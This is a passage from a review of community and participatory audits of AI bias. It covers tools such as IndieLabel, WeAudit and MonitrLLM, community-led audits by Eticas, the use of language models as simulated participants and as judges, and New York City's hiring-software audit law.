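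1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole scale, with extra comments near the line between toxic and harmless.
2. IndieLabel uses these ratings to train a model of the user's opinions, which takes about 30 seconds. The model predicts how the user would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The user picks a topic from a menu or defines one by listing words.
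4. A chart shows where Perspective's scores agree with the user's predicted ratings and where they differ.
5. The user reads some of the comments in dispute, selects examples and adds notes on what Perspective got wrong. The result is a report for the developer.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The second step uses collaborative filtering, a technique that online shops use to recommend products. Perspective's training data include individual ratings from many people. Suppose a user called Rosa doesn't mind swearing but finds jokes about disability very toxic. Roughly speaking, the model finds past raters with similar tastes and uses their ratings to predict hers.

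IndieLabel starts with the user's opinion and identifies where the software's labels differ from it, whereas most tests use the software's label as the standard and measure whether people agree.

Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 17 people who had no technical training. The participants found problems that expert audits had already reported, and some that had received less attention. Perspective often missed veiled hate and too readily flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. Chance and colleagues later found the same fault with reclaimed slurs using a different method, so that finding was probably not an artefact of the tool.

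The auditors sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others thought nobody should use it. Lam told Stanford HAI that she wants developers to see such differences and decide openly how their system should handle them.

The predictions may be least reliable for users who know things that few others do. If hardly any past raters knew that "Suédois" can be a code for North Africans, a user who does know may get predicted ratings based on people who don't. The user can improve the model by rating more comments, and reads the examples before reporting them, so a bad prediction won't necessarily end up in the report. But it could still hide a problem, because the chart would show agreement where the user would have objected.

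Lam would like developers to invite users to audit a system before its release, when changes are easier. If a developer refuses, another organisation could host the audit, provided it could get a suitable dataset. Lam said "an unfortunate downside" of this approach is "that you're relying on public pressure". In its account of the 17 audits, Stanford HAI did not mention any resulting change to Perspective.

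### WeAudit

A developer willing to act still needs reports clear enough to use. For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched 11 members of the public test an image generator and interviewed seven people who work on AI products. The testers often sensed that a picture was wrong but struggled to explain why. The practitioners wanted to know what users had seen, why they found it harmful and whom it would harm.

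The researchers then built WeAudit, a website where users compare pictures from two prompts side by side and fill in a form with those three questions. Users also describe what the pictures would look like if the developer fixed the problem. They can tick a box if the harm concerns their own identity, or people and communities they know.

In the trial, 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion. Over the next three weeks, they could discuss each other's findings on a forum. The students wrote 164 reports, and 17 of them posted 62 comments. Comparing prompts seems to have helped students notice problems. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they looked at those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three-quarters of the reports involved such a comparison.

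Deng and colleagues showed the reports to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI, most of them at large US companies, and asked what they could use:

| What users provided | What practitioners thought they could do with it |
|---|---|
| An explanation of who was harmed and why | Understand why a community would object to a picture |
| A tick to show that the harm concerned the user's own identity or community | Give the report more weight without collecting personal details |
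| Comments expressing surprise at someone else's report | Decide which problems to fix first |
| Reasons for disagreeing with a report | Understand disputes that a majority vote would hide |

The practitioners expected open-ended answers to be hard to analyse in large numbers, and some wanted users to rate the severity of each harm. The researchers also found dozens of the reports hard to interpret. They suggest this may be partly because the form did not ask users what the pictures were for.

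The students had not audited the practitioners' products, so the practitioners were only imagining how they might use such reports. They found the reports useful to read, but the study does not show that anyone fixed a product because of them.

Ranking problems by how surprising they are may also overlook harmful stereotypes that everyone is used to. One practitioner valued surprise because it suggested what might cause trouble for the company on Twitter. Deng and colleagues point out that this serves the company's reputation more than the people affected.

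The students were also unrepresentative. The researchers chose them to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an untested tool, a reasonable precaution that nevertheless limits what the trial can show. Race and gender accounted for 69% of the tags students used to describe affected groups. WeAudit displays topics that few people have explored, which led one student to test prompts about disability, but the imbalance remained.

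Students could also look at examples from earlier expert audits. Those who viewed more examples reported more harms per prompt, but they often copied the examples. One student saw a comparison of "professional hairstyles" with "unprofessional hairstyles" and immediately reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much the students discovered for themselves.

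The researchers then paid 84 people on Prolific to check whether the reports made sense. On average, 80% of the checkers understood why the writer found the pictures harmful. In a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the checkers didn't. Deng and colleagues suspect that the writers of these reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. A company that discarded every report most checkers didn't understand might therefore lose the reports it most needed, those from underrepresented groups.

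Paying users fairly is difficult too, because much of their work never appears in a report. The students tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they submitted. If two people each tested 30 sets, and one wrote ten reports while the other wrote two, they would earn $30 and $6 at $3 a report. Hourly pay would be fairer, but one practitioner worried about people who only pretend to test. Still, of the 17 students who answered a survey four months later, 15 said the session had made them more aware of how AI can cause harm.

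### Bias bounties and participation-washing

A bias bounty is a contest in which a company invites outsiders to find bias in its system. Twitter launched its first in 2021, for the cropping software that its users had investigated the year before. Bounties add a reward, a deadline and a direct route to the people who can fix the problem. They can also attract skilled people the company wouldn't have thought to hire.

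The company that runs a bounty picks the system and judges the entries, and people who search hard but don't win may get nothing. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum describe the method of the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms with civil society groups. They object that bounties leave individuals to investigate and build a technical case alone, which favours people who already have technical skills and good access to computers.

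A company can also hold a contest or consultation and advertise it without changing anything, which critics call participation-washing. They also object to extractive participation, in which a community gives a project data or credibility and gets little in return.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) suggests that a project should count as participatory only if affected people have a documented way to influence a decision about the system, such as what problem it should solve or how to oversee it. Testing a product on users does not count if their views can't affect such a decision. By this standard, a bounty would need a commitment to act on what entrants find, or at least to respond publicly. The WeAudit trial would not qualify because the students had no say over Stable Diffusion, though the researchers presented it only as a trial of their tool.

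Mushkani found 131 projects that met the standard. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. The records come from public documents found mainly through English and German searches, so they may miss projects that published little or used other languages.

Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019) found in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* that participation can change a project. They had planned a toolkit to help government employees find bias in public technology. Such a toolkit was clearly needed, because the staff who carried out Seattle's 2017 surveillance technology law did not think of any of the city's systems as algorithmic, even though several used machine learning.

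A civil rights organisation persuaded Katell and colleagues to design the toolkit for community organisers instead. The organisers also made them simplify it, because the precise descriptions that data scientists preferred overwhelmed people without technical training. The finished toolkit contained a flowchart for recognising an algorithmic system, a list of questions about how it might fail or discriminate, and a demonstration of face recognition. The researchers also wanted people to ask whether a democratic society should use face recognition at all. Companies are unlikely to offer prizes for answering that question.

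The organisers therefore influenced what the researchers built and for whom. The paper was written while the toolkit was still in development, so it could not show whether the toolkit then influenced any government's use of technology.

### A search engine audit

Researchers who run a workshop can decide what participants test but let them choose the standards. The PHAWM project develops methods and software that help people without AI expertise to audit AI systems. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), whose team includes PHAWM researchers, applied this idea to search engines. They held three workshops with 21 people, who each received £40 for two and a half hours. Before using the search engine, participants wrote down what they wanted from search results, such as relevance, accuracy and lack of bias.

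They then searched a copy of Wikipedia for "famous doctor". An older ranking method, which matches keywords, mostly returned pages that happened to contain the words. A newer one, which uses a neural network to rank pages by meaning, returned biographies of doctors. On a standard measure of relevance from 0 to 1, the older method scored 0.09 and the newer one 1.

Participants preferred the second list but saw a problem with it. One group wrote: "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European." Rezk and colleagues conclude that participants can find harms that the usual measures of search quality miss. The example only partly supports this, because a relevance score isn't meant to detect bias, and an auditor who counted the men and women would have seen the same pattern. The researchers had also already shown participants search results for "chemist" that lacked gender and ethnic diversity,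 which gave them a hint of what to look for.

In the last task, participants initially missed a manipulated search result. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of the Wikipedia biography of a woman named Helen Keaney. When participants searched for Tylenol, an American brand of painkiller, the added words moved her page from 17th place into the top five. Participants became suspicious only after the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely. Although they knew they were taking part in an audit, they trusted the neural ranking because it had given them good results earlier.

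Organisers of a fairness audit could plant errors to estimate how many problems their participants miss. Suppose they hide five demeaning chatbot replies among hundreds of real ones, and participants find three of the five. If participants also find 12 real problems, and real problems are as easy to spot as planted ones, there are probably about 20 in all (12 divided by 0.6), so about eight remain. With only five planted replies, the estimate would be rough, but it would give readers a reason not to treat the 12 as a complete list.

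Besides inspecting results, participants asked where the articles came from, how the software ranked them and how a user could report a harmful result. One version of the search engine had filters and a button that balanced the results automatically. A participant compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

### The Queer in AI workshop

In the search engine audit, university researchers chose the tasks and recruited the participants. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which members of the affected community did both. The organisers belong to Queer in AI, a group for queer people who work in the field. In a 90-minute session at a 2025 conference, they divided 16 queer attendees into four groups and gave each group a description of one type of system.

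Each group had 30 minutes to list harms under four headings taken from research on the risks children face online. "Content" harms come from what a system produces or removes, and "conduct" harms come from behaviour it makes possible. "Contact" harms concern the connections the system creates or breaks, and "contract" harms concern the terms people have to accept. The groups also noted the stage of development at which each harm began.

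| Scenario | Some of the harms participants described |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot for young queer people | Therapists' transcripts may teach it to treat queerness as an illness; it may agree with users when a therapist would challenge them |
| Free chatbot paid for by personalised advertising | It may use what people disclose about their sexuality or mental health to target them, for example with conversion therapy |
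| Software that removes sexual images | Its definition of "sexually explicit" may treat queer bodies as more obscene; creators can't learn why it removed their work |
| People labelling hateful posts to train moderation software | Queer workers read hatred of people like themselves for low pay; a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful" is too crude for drag or health advice |

The first group also thought the benefits of access to a chatbot may outweigh the harms for a young person who has no accepting therapist nearby, or who would be in danger if anyone found out they had seen one.

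All four groups traced harms to the earliest stages, when developers define the problem and collect data. Pranav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who tests only outputs will miss the causes. They acknowledge, however, that the groups may have reached similar answers because they used similar worksheets, with prompts such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?"

Pranav and colleagues conclude in their abstract that community audits find harms that "aggregate evaluation methods risk overlooking", but they are more cautious in their limitations section. They did not compare the workshop with a non-participatory audit of the same systems, so they say they cannot demonstrate that it found anything a technical audit would miss, and they call it a proof of concept. They also support many of the participants' concerns with published research, which makes the concerns more credible but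 suggests that a well-read outsider could have listed some of them.

The participants were easy to recruit because they were already at an AI conference, and they had backgrounds in AI research or policy. Táíwò describes this problem, in which a group's better-placed members are the ones who get invited. Their training may have helped them trace harms back to the data, but a queer teenager who confides in a chatbot every night might have raised different concerns. Pranav and colleagues recommend trying the method with people who have no technical background.

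The groups also discussed types of system rather than particular products. They could therefore draw on experience of many products, but they had no company to send the findings to. Birhane and colleagues define an audit as having a named target, so the exercise was closer to an impact assessment than an audit under their definition.

The fourth scenario raises a problem for audits. Pranav and colleagues cite reports of Kenyan workers who labelled harmful content for less than $2 an hour, with too little psychological support. Queer workers in countries that criminalise homosexuality may be unable to explain their distress without putting themselves at risk. An auditor who asks queer people to judge a thousand homophobic replies could do similar harm on a smaller scale. The auditor can reduce this harm by paying for time rather than output, warning people what they will read, and letting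 them skip items or stop without losing pay. Computers can handle the obvious cases, so people read only those that need their knowledge.

### Community-led audits

In a community-led audit, the affected group's needs determine the purpose from the start. Eticas's method has nine steps, in an order that can vary:

1. Listen to the community and choose a system to audit.
2. Study how the system works and how people experience it.
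3. Identify everyone involved, from the developers to those affected indirectly.
4. Find out what data the auditors can legally obtain.
5. Form an alliance with the community and organisations that work with it.
6. Agree on the questions, methods and timetable, and on how the community will use the results.
7. Collect the data.
8. Analyse them together, with the community leading on matters it knows best.
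9. Recommend changes, in a form the community can use to demand them.

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend planning what will follow an audit, such as a lawsuit or a campaign, while designing it. This makes sense because a court may require different evidence than a newspaper would.

The community's share of the work depends on the audit method. Members can act as test users or donate records of their normal use of a system. If the auditors use simulated accounts or read the source code, members mostly advise. In the European Union, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so a group of users can request their data and pool them for the auditor, who might have no other way to see inside the system.

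Eticas used its approach to audit RisCanvi, software that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Hardly any public data existed, so Eticas worked with Iridia, an organisation that defends prisoners' rights. Iridia identified the people to interview, built trust with them and was essential to the interviews. The team spoke to prisoners, prison staff, a person who validates the software's assessments, and professionals and campaigners who work in or around the prisons. It also used substitute data to test the software's predictions statistically.

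The interviews showed that the prisoners whose lives the software affected were the least aware that it existed. Prison staff, who supplied its information, did not know how it worked and felt unable to contradict its risk levels. This matters because officials often defend such software by saying that a human makes the final decision. An auditor with only the scores and outcomes could have counted how often staff overruled the software, but would not have learned that they felt unable to.

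The interviews don't show that RisCanvi treats one group of prisoners worse than another. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues call its results "dubious" but give no figures from the statistical test. "Community-led" may also be too strong a description, because Iridia campaigns on behalf of prisoners, and Galdon-Clavell and colleagues do not say that prisoners themselves chose the questions. They acknowledge that the degree of community participation has varied from one audit to another.

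Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, a shorter web version of the paper, claims that such audits "expose biases, and drive change", and lists campaigns, policy proposals and lawsuits as ways to do so. The longer paper describes three audits and reports no change to any of the systems, though changes may have come later or gone unmentioned. Its evidence is mainly about how communities help auditors, with little on whether they benefit from the audits themselves.

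### Control over a community's data

The information that makes a community-led audit possible can also endanger the community. In an audit still unfinished in January 2025, Eticas was studying whether ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Bolt charge higher prices or provide worse service in Roma settlements. Many of these settlements are informal and do not appear in official records, partly because Roma people have reason to distrust government censuses. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities in Spain for many years, gave Eticas its own data on where Roma people live.

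Eticas needed the locations of Roma settlements to compare them with other neighbourhoods, but a map of the settlements could help someone who wanted to evict or attack the people in them. Eticas's rules require written consent that covers what data the auditors will collect, how long they will keep it and who will see it. Auditors should remove names, replace exact figures with ranges and publish only combined or artificial data. Anyone who wants the original data has to apply for access.

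These rules protect individuals better than groups. A resident can agree to share her own travel records, but she can't consent on behalf of her neighbours to publishing the location of the settlement. Eticas also aims to publish its code and data so that others can repeat its audits, but the rules limit what it can publish.

Anonymity is even harder to protect when the data are faces, because an auditor can remove a volunteer's name but can't blur the face without spoiling the test. Eticas has audited Azul, a system from the insurer Zurich that prices life insurance by scanning a customer's face to estimate age, weight relative to height and whether the person smokes. To test how Azul treated people with Down syndrome, Eticas recruited volunteers through Cedown Jerez, an organisation that supports them.

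*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension for reporting on conversations with ChatGPT, offers communities a way to keep more control. Users describe what they wanted and how it went, give a rating from 1 to 5, and attach a link that lets the researchers retrieve the whole conversation. They don't need an account, and they can view or delete their reports at any time. The software is free to copy, so a community could run it on its own server and change the questions.

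In a two-week trial, 26 US college students submitted 206 reports on their ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 of the 194 conversations (23%) the students' comments or ratings showed that ChatGPT had not done what they needed. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 but noted that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate, which an auditor could not have learned from the rating alone.

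The trial measured ChatGPT's usefulness but not its fairness. A community could add a question about whether a reply made assumptions about the user's background. It would then need similar reports from other users to see whether those users were treated better. It would also need a more systematic sample, because the students reported only conversations they thought worth discussing. The prizes, six $50 gift cards raffled among the students, cost less than $1.50 per report.

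The researchers also wrote the questions and decided what counted as a failure. They say a real community-centred project should let members do both, and should settle who owns the data and what the host institution owes contributors. A community that ran its own copy of the software could keep its conversations on its own server and decide which ones to show a journalist or a regulator, though the software would give it no way to make OpenAI respond.

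## Whether AI models can supply the missing knowledge

People who know a community well are hard to recruit, and they can't read everything a chatbot writes. A language model can read far more, and its training text covers many communities that a given auditor knows nothing about. Researchers have tried models in three roles:

| Use | What the model would have to get right |
|---|---|
| Answering as a simulated member of a group | What members would say, and how much they would differ from one another |
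| Writing test cases | Which situations are likely to bring out bias, described realistically |
| Judging outputs, as a model judge | Which outputs people who know the group would find harmful, without flagging harmless ones |

Mistakes matter least when a model writes test cases, because an auditor can throw out a bad one. When a model simulates participants or acts as a judge, its mistakes may go unnoticed unless someone compares its responses with those of people.

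### Simulated participants

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared the answers of four models with those of 3,200 people in the United States. In the summer of 2023, the researchers told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna to answer questions from the perspective of one of 16 identities. People with each identity answered the same questions, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

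When asked what life is like in American society, the simulated members often sounded like outsiders. For people with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each of four models). For non-binary people, this was true in 16 of 24. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because writers seldom state their identity online, so the words "blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, much of it written by people who can see.

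The models' answers also varied less than people's. A hundred answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points on a rating scale. Simulated non-binary people repeatedly described others ignoring their pronouns, while a real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they". Raising the setting that controls randomness made GPT-4's answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's. Replacing "Black woman" in the prompt with a name common among Black women usually made the answers more like those Black women gave, though they still differed.

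Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal when the task was to rate messages for toxicity. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a larger and more recent study, did find a problem with ratings. It compared the ratings of 23 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with those of 971 people who had judged how offensive, polite or intimate various texts were. When the prompt mentioned no identity, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters.

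Telling a model to answer as a Black rater made this worse in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 higher than the average rater, but the instruction raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average rater did, yet the instruction to answer as a woman raised scores by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that these groups take offence easily, and an auditor who used them in place of human raters would have been measuring that stereotype.

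### Estimating a group's opinion

An auditor can also ask a model to predict a group's opinion without impersonating anyone. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. They used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of the group had already judged. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

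A model could estimate women's views as accurately as four women's ratings do and still be far from the truth. Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. An estimate from one woman's answer would be either 0% or 100%, so it would typically be off by about 49 percentage points. The average of four women's answers would typically be off by 24 points, and the average of 50 by 7. An auditor who can afford only four ratings per item might still do as well with such a model.

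The models' errors grew as groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common groups. People also did significantly better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting a model reason at length sometimes increased its error, because the model moved from predicting people's reactions to applying a definition of toxicity.

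Amin and colleagues report more favourable results than Occhipinti and colleagues, perhaps because predicting a percentage is easier than reproducing a group's whole range of ratings. The two studies also used different models and texts, so comparing them doesn't show which way of asking is better.

### Writing test cases

Models are more useful for producing test material, if people check it. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) wanted short stories containing subtle ableism (prejudice against disabled people). They asked GPT-4o for stories about disabled people doing a job or completing a task, without asking for prejudice. Three people with the relevant disability read each story, and the researchers generated replacements until at least two of the three readers agreed that the story was ableist. In one story, a blind character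 feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her coffee fills the room.

This gave the researchers seven stories of similar length and style, one for each type of disability. However, the stories contain only the kinds of ableism that GPT-4o tends to write, and a human author's prejudices might take other forms.

A model can also produce matched pairs of images that would be difficult to find. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to generate American and Chinese versions of the same subject, such as a festive meal, with similar lighting and composition. Three experts who knew both cultures wrote the questions about the pictures.

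Auditors can get a wide range of ideas from a model without asking it to brainstorm as a Black woman, then as an older man, and so on. Wang and colleagues found that personas with random details, such as a pet or a favourite meal, produced as much variety or more. Demographic personas can also bring stereotypes into an audit that tests for them. When GPT-4 played a Black woman, for example, it opened with phrases such as "Hey girl!"

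### Model judges

Most of the evidence concerns models as judges. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha collected 175 ableist comments and 25 non-ableist ones, mostly from social media. Four models, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people rated them from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
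|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Phutane and colleagues emphasise the mismatch between AI and disabled people, but on the ableist comments, GPT-4 Turbo's and Llama 3.1's average ableism ratings were closer to disabled people's than non-disabled people's were. On the other comments, non-disabled people's average almost matched disabled people's, while both models' averages were higher. An auditor choosing between these models and a non-disabled rater would have to decide whether it is worse to underrate ableism or to see it in comments that contain none.

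Averages can hide large errors on individual comments. GPT-4 gave a toxicity rating of 3.80 to a comment calling autism a gift that makes you smart, while disabled people gave it 9.67. Claude gave an ableism rating of 6.6 to a post objecting to a slur against people with dwarfism, while disabled people gave it 1.33. Another 40 disabled people read the models' explanations and often found them generic or judgmental.

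Smith and colleagues got a better result with the newer GPT-4o. They had it mark and explain the ableism in their seven stories, then compared its notes with a set compiled from the notes of 110 disabled people. Just over 100 other disabled people read both sets, believing that both came from AI. These readers agreed with each set about 72% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's notes and 23.4% preferred the human ones.

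The preference seems to reflect clearer writing more than better judgement. Readers also rated only the phrases that each set of notes had marked, so the study measured how often readers accepted the marks but not how much ableism either set missed.

*JuICE* (2026) measures how well models find cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers. It covers 1,050 answers about everyday tasks in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in which 44 native speakers marked or confirmed errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged matched one. Claude Opus 4.7 found fewer errors (36%), but more of its flags (55%) matched one. Some of the unmatched flags may also have been right, because the list of errors isn't exhaustive. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted unaided.

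The models did worst at noticing when an answer left out something a local reader would consider essential. Even the best judges among them found only 19% to 31% of these omissions. They also often missed details that had the wrong associations for local readers. One Indonesian story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. An auditor looking for representational harm needs to notice the same kinds of omissions and associations, although not every error in *JuICE* is demeaning.

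An AI judge can also work well for one community and poorly for another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities scored AI-generated picture stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit. Five models, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories. The correlations between the models' scores and people's were 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo of western Kenya, but 0.26 to 0.40 for the AmaXhosa of South Africa, where none was statistically significant after correction. The human raters agreed with one another about equally well in both communities, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the difference.

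People gave Xichangana stories from Mozambique an average score of 24.5, while the models gave them scores in the 60s. One participant complained that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. The figures for each community are rough because only 19 people took part, but they suggest that an auditor who had checked GPT-5.5 against Luo raters should not have trusted it on the other communities.

Lee and colleagues found that how accurate a judge appears also depends on whose ratings an auditor compares it with. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated 626 pictures on questions of taste or suitability, and the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated. For example, convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many Chinese people. On a five-point scale, ratings from six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, differed from the Americans' ratings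 by an average of 1.37 points and from the Chinese annotators' by 1.03.

The models may have seemed closer to Chinese tastes because they rarely gave anything a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese annotators were often the more generous group on this set of pictures. Where the Americans' average was 2 or lower, the models gave a score that low only 10% to 24% of the time. Telling them to answer as Americans raised this to 27% at most. A model that avoids low scores will understate harm, whatever it knows about a culture.

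### The circularity objection

A judge model trained on much the same text as the system it checks may share the bias it is supposed to detect. A model that names a sanitation worker Valmiki does so because its training text links the name to the job. A judge trained on the same text may rate the sentence as ordinary.

Auditors sometimes use several judges to avoid this, but that helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 40% of demeaning replies. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 6.4% of these replies (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they make the same mistakes, all three will miss the same 40%, and their agreement will make the auditor more confident in the wrong judgments.

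*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found signs that models share mistakes when rating answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, agreed with one another as well as people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but their agreement with people was only 0.207. On whether an answer met requirements that anyone could check, the correlation between models and people was 0.418, close to the 0.474 among people. Averaging ratings from more models moved the result towards the models' shared view, not people's. The study measured the quality of answers, not social bias, but judgements of insult are at least as subjective.

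Despite this objection, a model can sometimes detect its own bias. GPT-4o wrote the ableist stories in Smith and colleagues' study, and disabled readers accepted its criticisms of them as often as they accepted other disabled people's. A model may be able to identify a phrase as patronising when asked, yet still use it in its own writing. In *JuICE*, defining the types of error and giving examples raised the share of errors that Gemma 4 found from 34% to 39%, so the model already had some of the knowledge but didn't use it without that help.

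A model can also draw on far more documented history than any one auditor. Few people know about Dalit surnames, Hawaiian plantations and French forum slang, but a model may have read about all three. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' average view of everyday behaviour better than nearly all individuals did. In *The Culture Within* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models judged whether responses fitted documented cultural norms, and their judgements matched human labels about 86% of the time.

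An AI model can't have read an insult that people only speak, or the lessons that Hawaiian immersion teachers keep offline. It will also miss a code word that forum users adopted after its training ended. Searching the web helps with recent changes, but only once someone has explained them there. Munir and colleagues warn that this gap in models' knowledge could widen if developers train new models on data that earlier models approved, because people's new objections would not reach the training data.

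### Letting models search and people check

These strengths and weaknesses suggest a division of labour in which a model reads everything and people judge a sample. *JuICE* used a similar approach to build its benchmark. Two native speakers and two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, separately marked errors in each answer, and native speakers then decided which marks to keep. People had identified an average of 2.26 errors per answer, while the finished collection has about seven, so the models suggested many errors that people had missed but later confirmed.

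Reviewers may have given some of those confirmations too readily. Munir and colleagues cite several studies in which people who checked a machine's labels tended to accept any plausible one, because disagreeing takes more effort. Reviewers should therefore see flagged and unflagged replies mixed together, without the judge's verdicts.

The unflagged replies matter because they are the only place to find the judge's misses. Suppose a model judge reads 10,000 chatbot replies and flags 600 as demeaning. People who know the group then check a random sample of each kind:

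| | Replies | Checked by people | Demeaning in the sample | Estimated demeaning in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 450 |
| Not flagged | 9,400 | 400 | 8 (2%) | 188 |

The judge missed 188 of the estimated 638 demeaning replies, or about 29%. An auditor who checked only the flagged replies would have found that a quarter of them were false alarms but learned nothing about the misses.

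The judge looks better on other measures. It classified 97% of all replies correctly, because most were harmless and it rarely flagged those. It also flagged 6.0% of replies as demeaning, close to the true share of about 6.4%, because its 150 false alarms nearly cancelled out its 188 misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore separates a judge's sensitivity (here, the 71% of demeaning replies it caught) from its specificity (the 98% of harmless replies it passed).

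The miss rate is a rough estimate because it depends on eight replies. The true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 45%. If the reviewers had seen the judge's verdicts and accepted four of the eight replies, the estimate would have fallen to 17%.

An auditor who needs only the overall rate can use a correction described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which subtracts the judge's average error on a sample that people have also labelled. Suppose people label a random 500 of the 10,000 replies and call 31 demeaning (6.2%), while the judge flagged 28 of the same 500 (5.6%). The judge's average error is −0.6 percentage points, and subtracting that from its 6.0% rate on all 10,000 replies gives a corrected rate of 6.6%.

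The human-labelled sample needs to be much larger than the 15-item minimum that the software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires. More than a third of random samples of 15 would contain no demeaning reply.

Ochieng and colleagues' results are a reason to estimate the miss rate separately for each community. If 500 of the 9,400 unflagged replies concern caste, a random sample of 400 would include only about 21 of them, so the auditor should draw a larger sample of the caste-related replies and have people who understand caste review it. Reviewers who don't understand caste would pass the same replies the judge passed, making the miss rate appear close to zero.

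Checking replies also can't reveal a harm that the test questions never brought out. If a model wrote all the questions and none was about marriage, the 10,000 replies might not show how the chatbot treats couples from different castes. Before the test begins, the auditor can ask the people who will review the replies what they would ask the chatbot.

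## What laws and standards ask auditors to know

Few laws require auditors to ask affected people what to test. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish selection rates for their hiring software. The European Union's AI Act will make some organisations assess a system's effect on people's rights before they use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an assessment method called HUDERIA.

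| Framework | Groups to test | Measure | Who does the work | Must affected people be heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two | Impact ratio, with no pass mark | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Whichever groups the organisation thinks its use will affect | None; the organisation describes the risks | The organisation using the system | No, but the Act recommends it |
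| NIST framework | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Staff outside the development team, or outside assessors | No, but the framework recommends it |
| HUDERIA | People whose rights the system could affect | How serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm is | The public body or company responsible | It is a main step, but the method is not binding |

None of the four tests what the person doing the work knows about the groups concerned.

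### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York law took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates, if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to override a human decision. The employer must have the software audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software.

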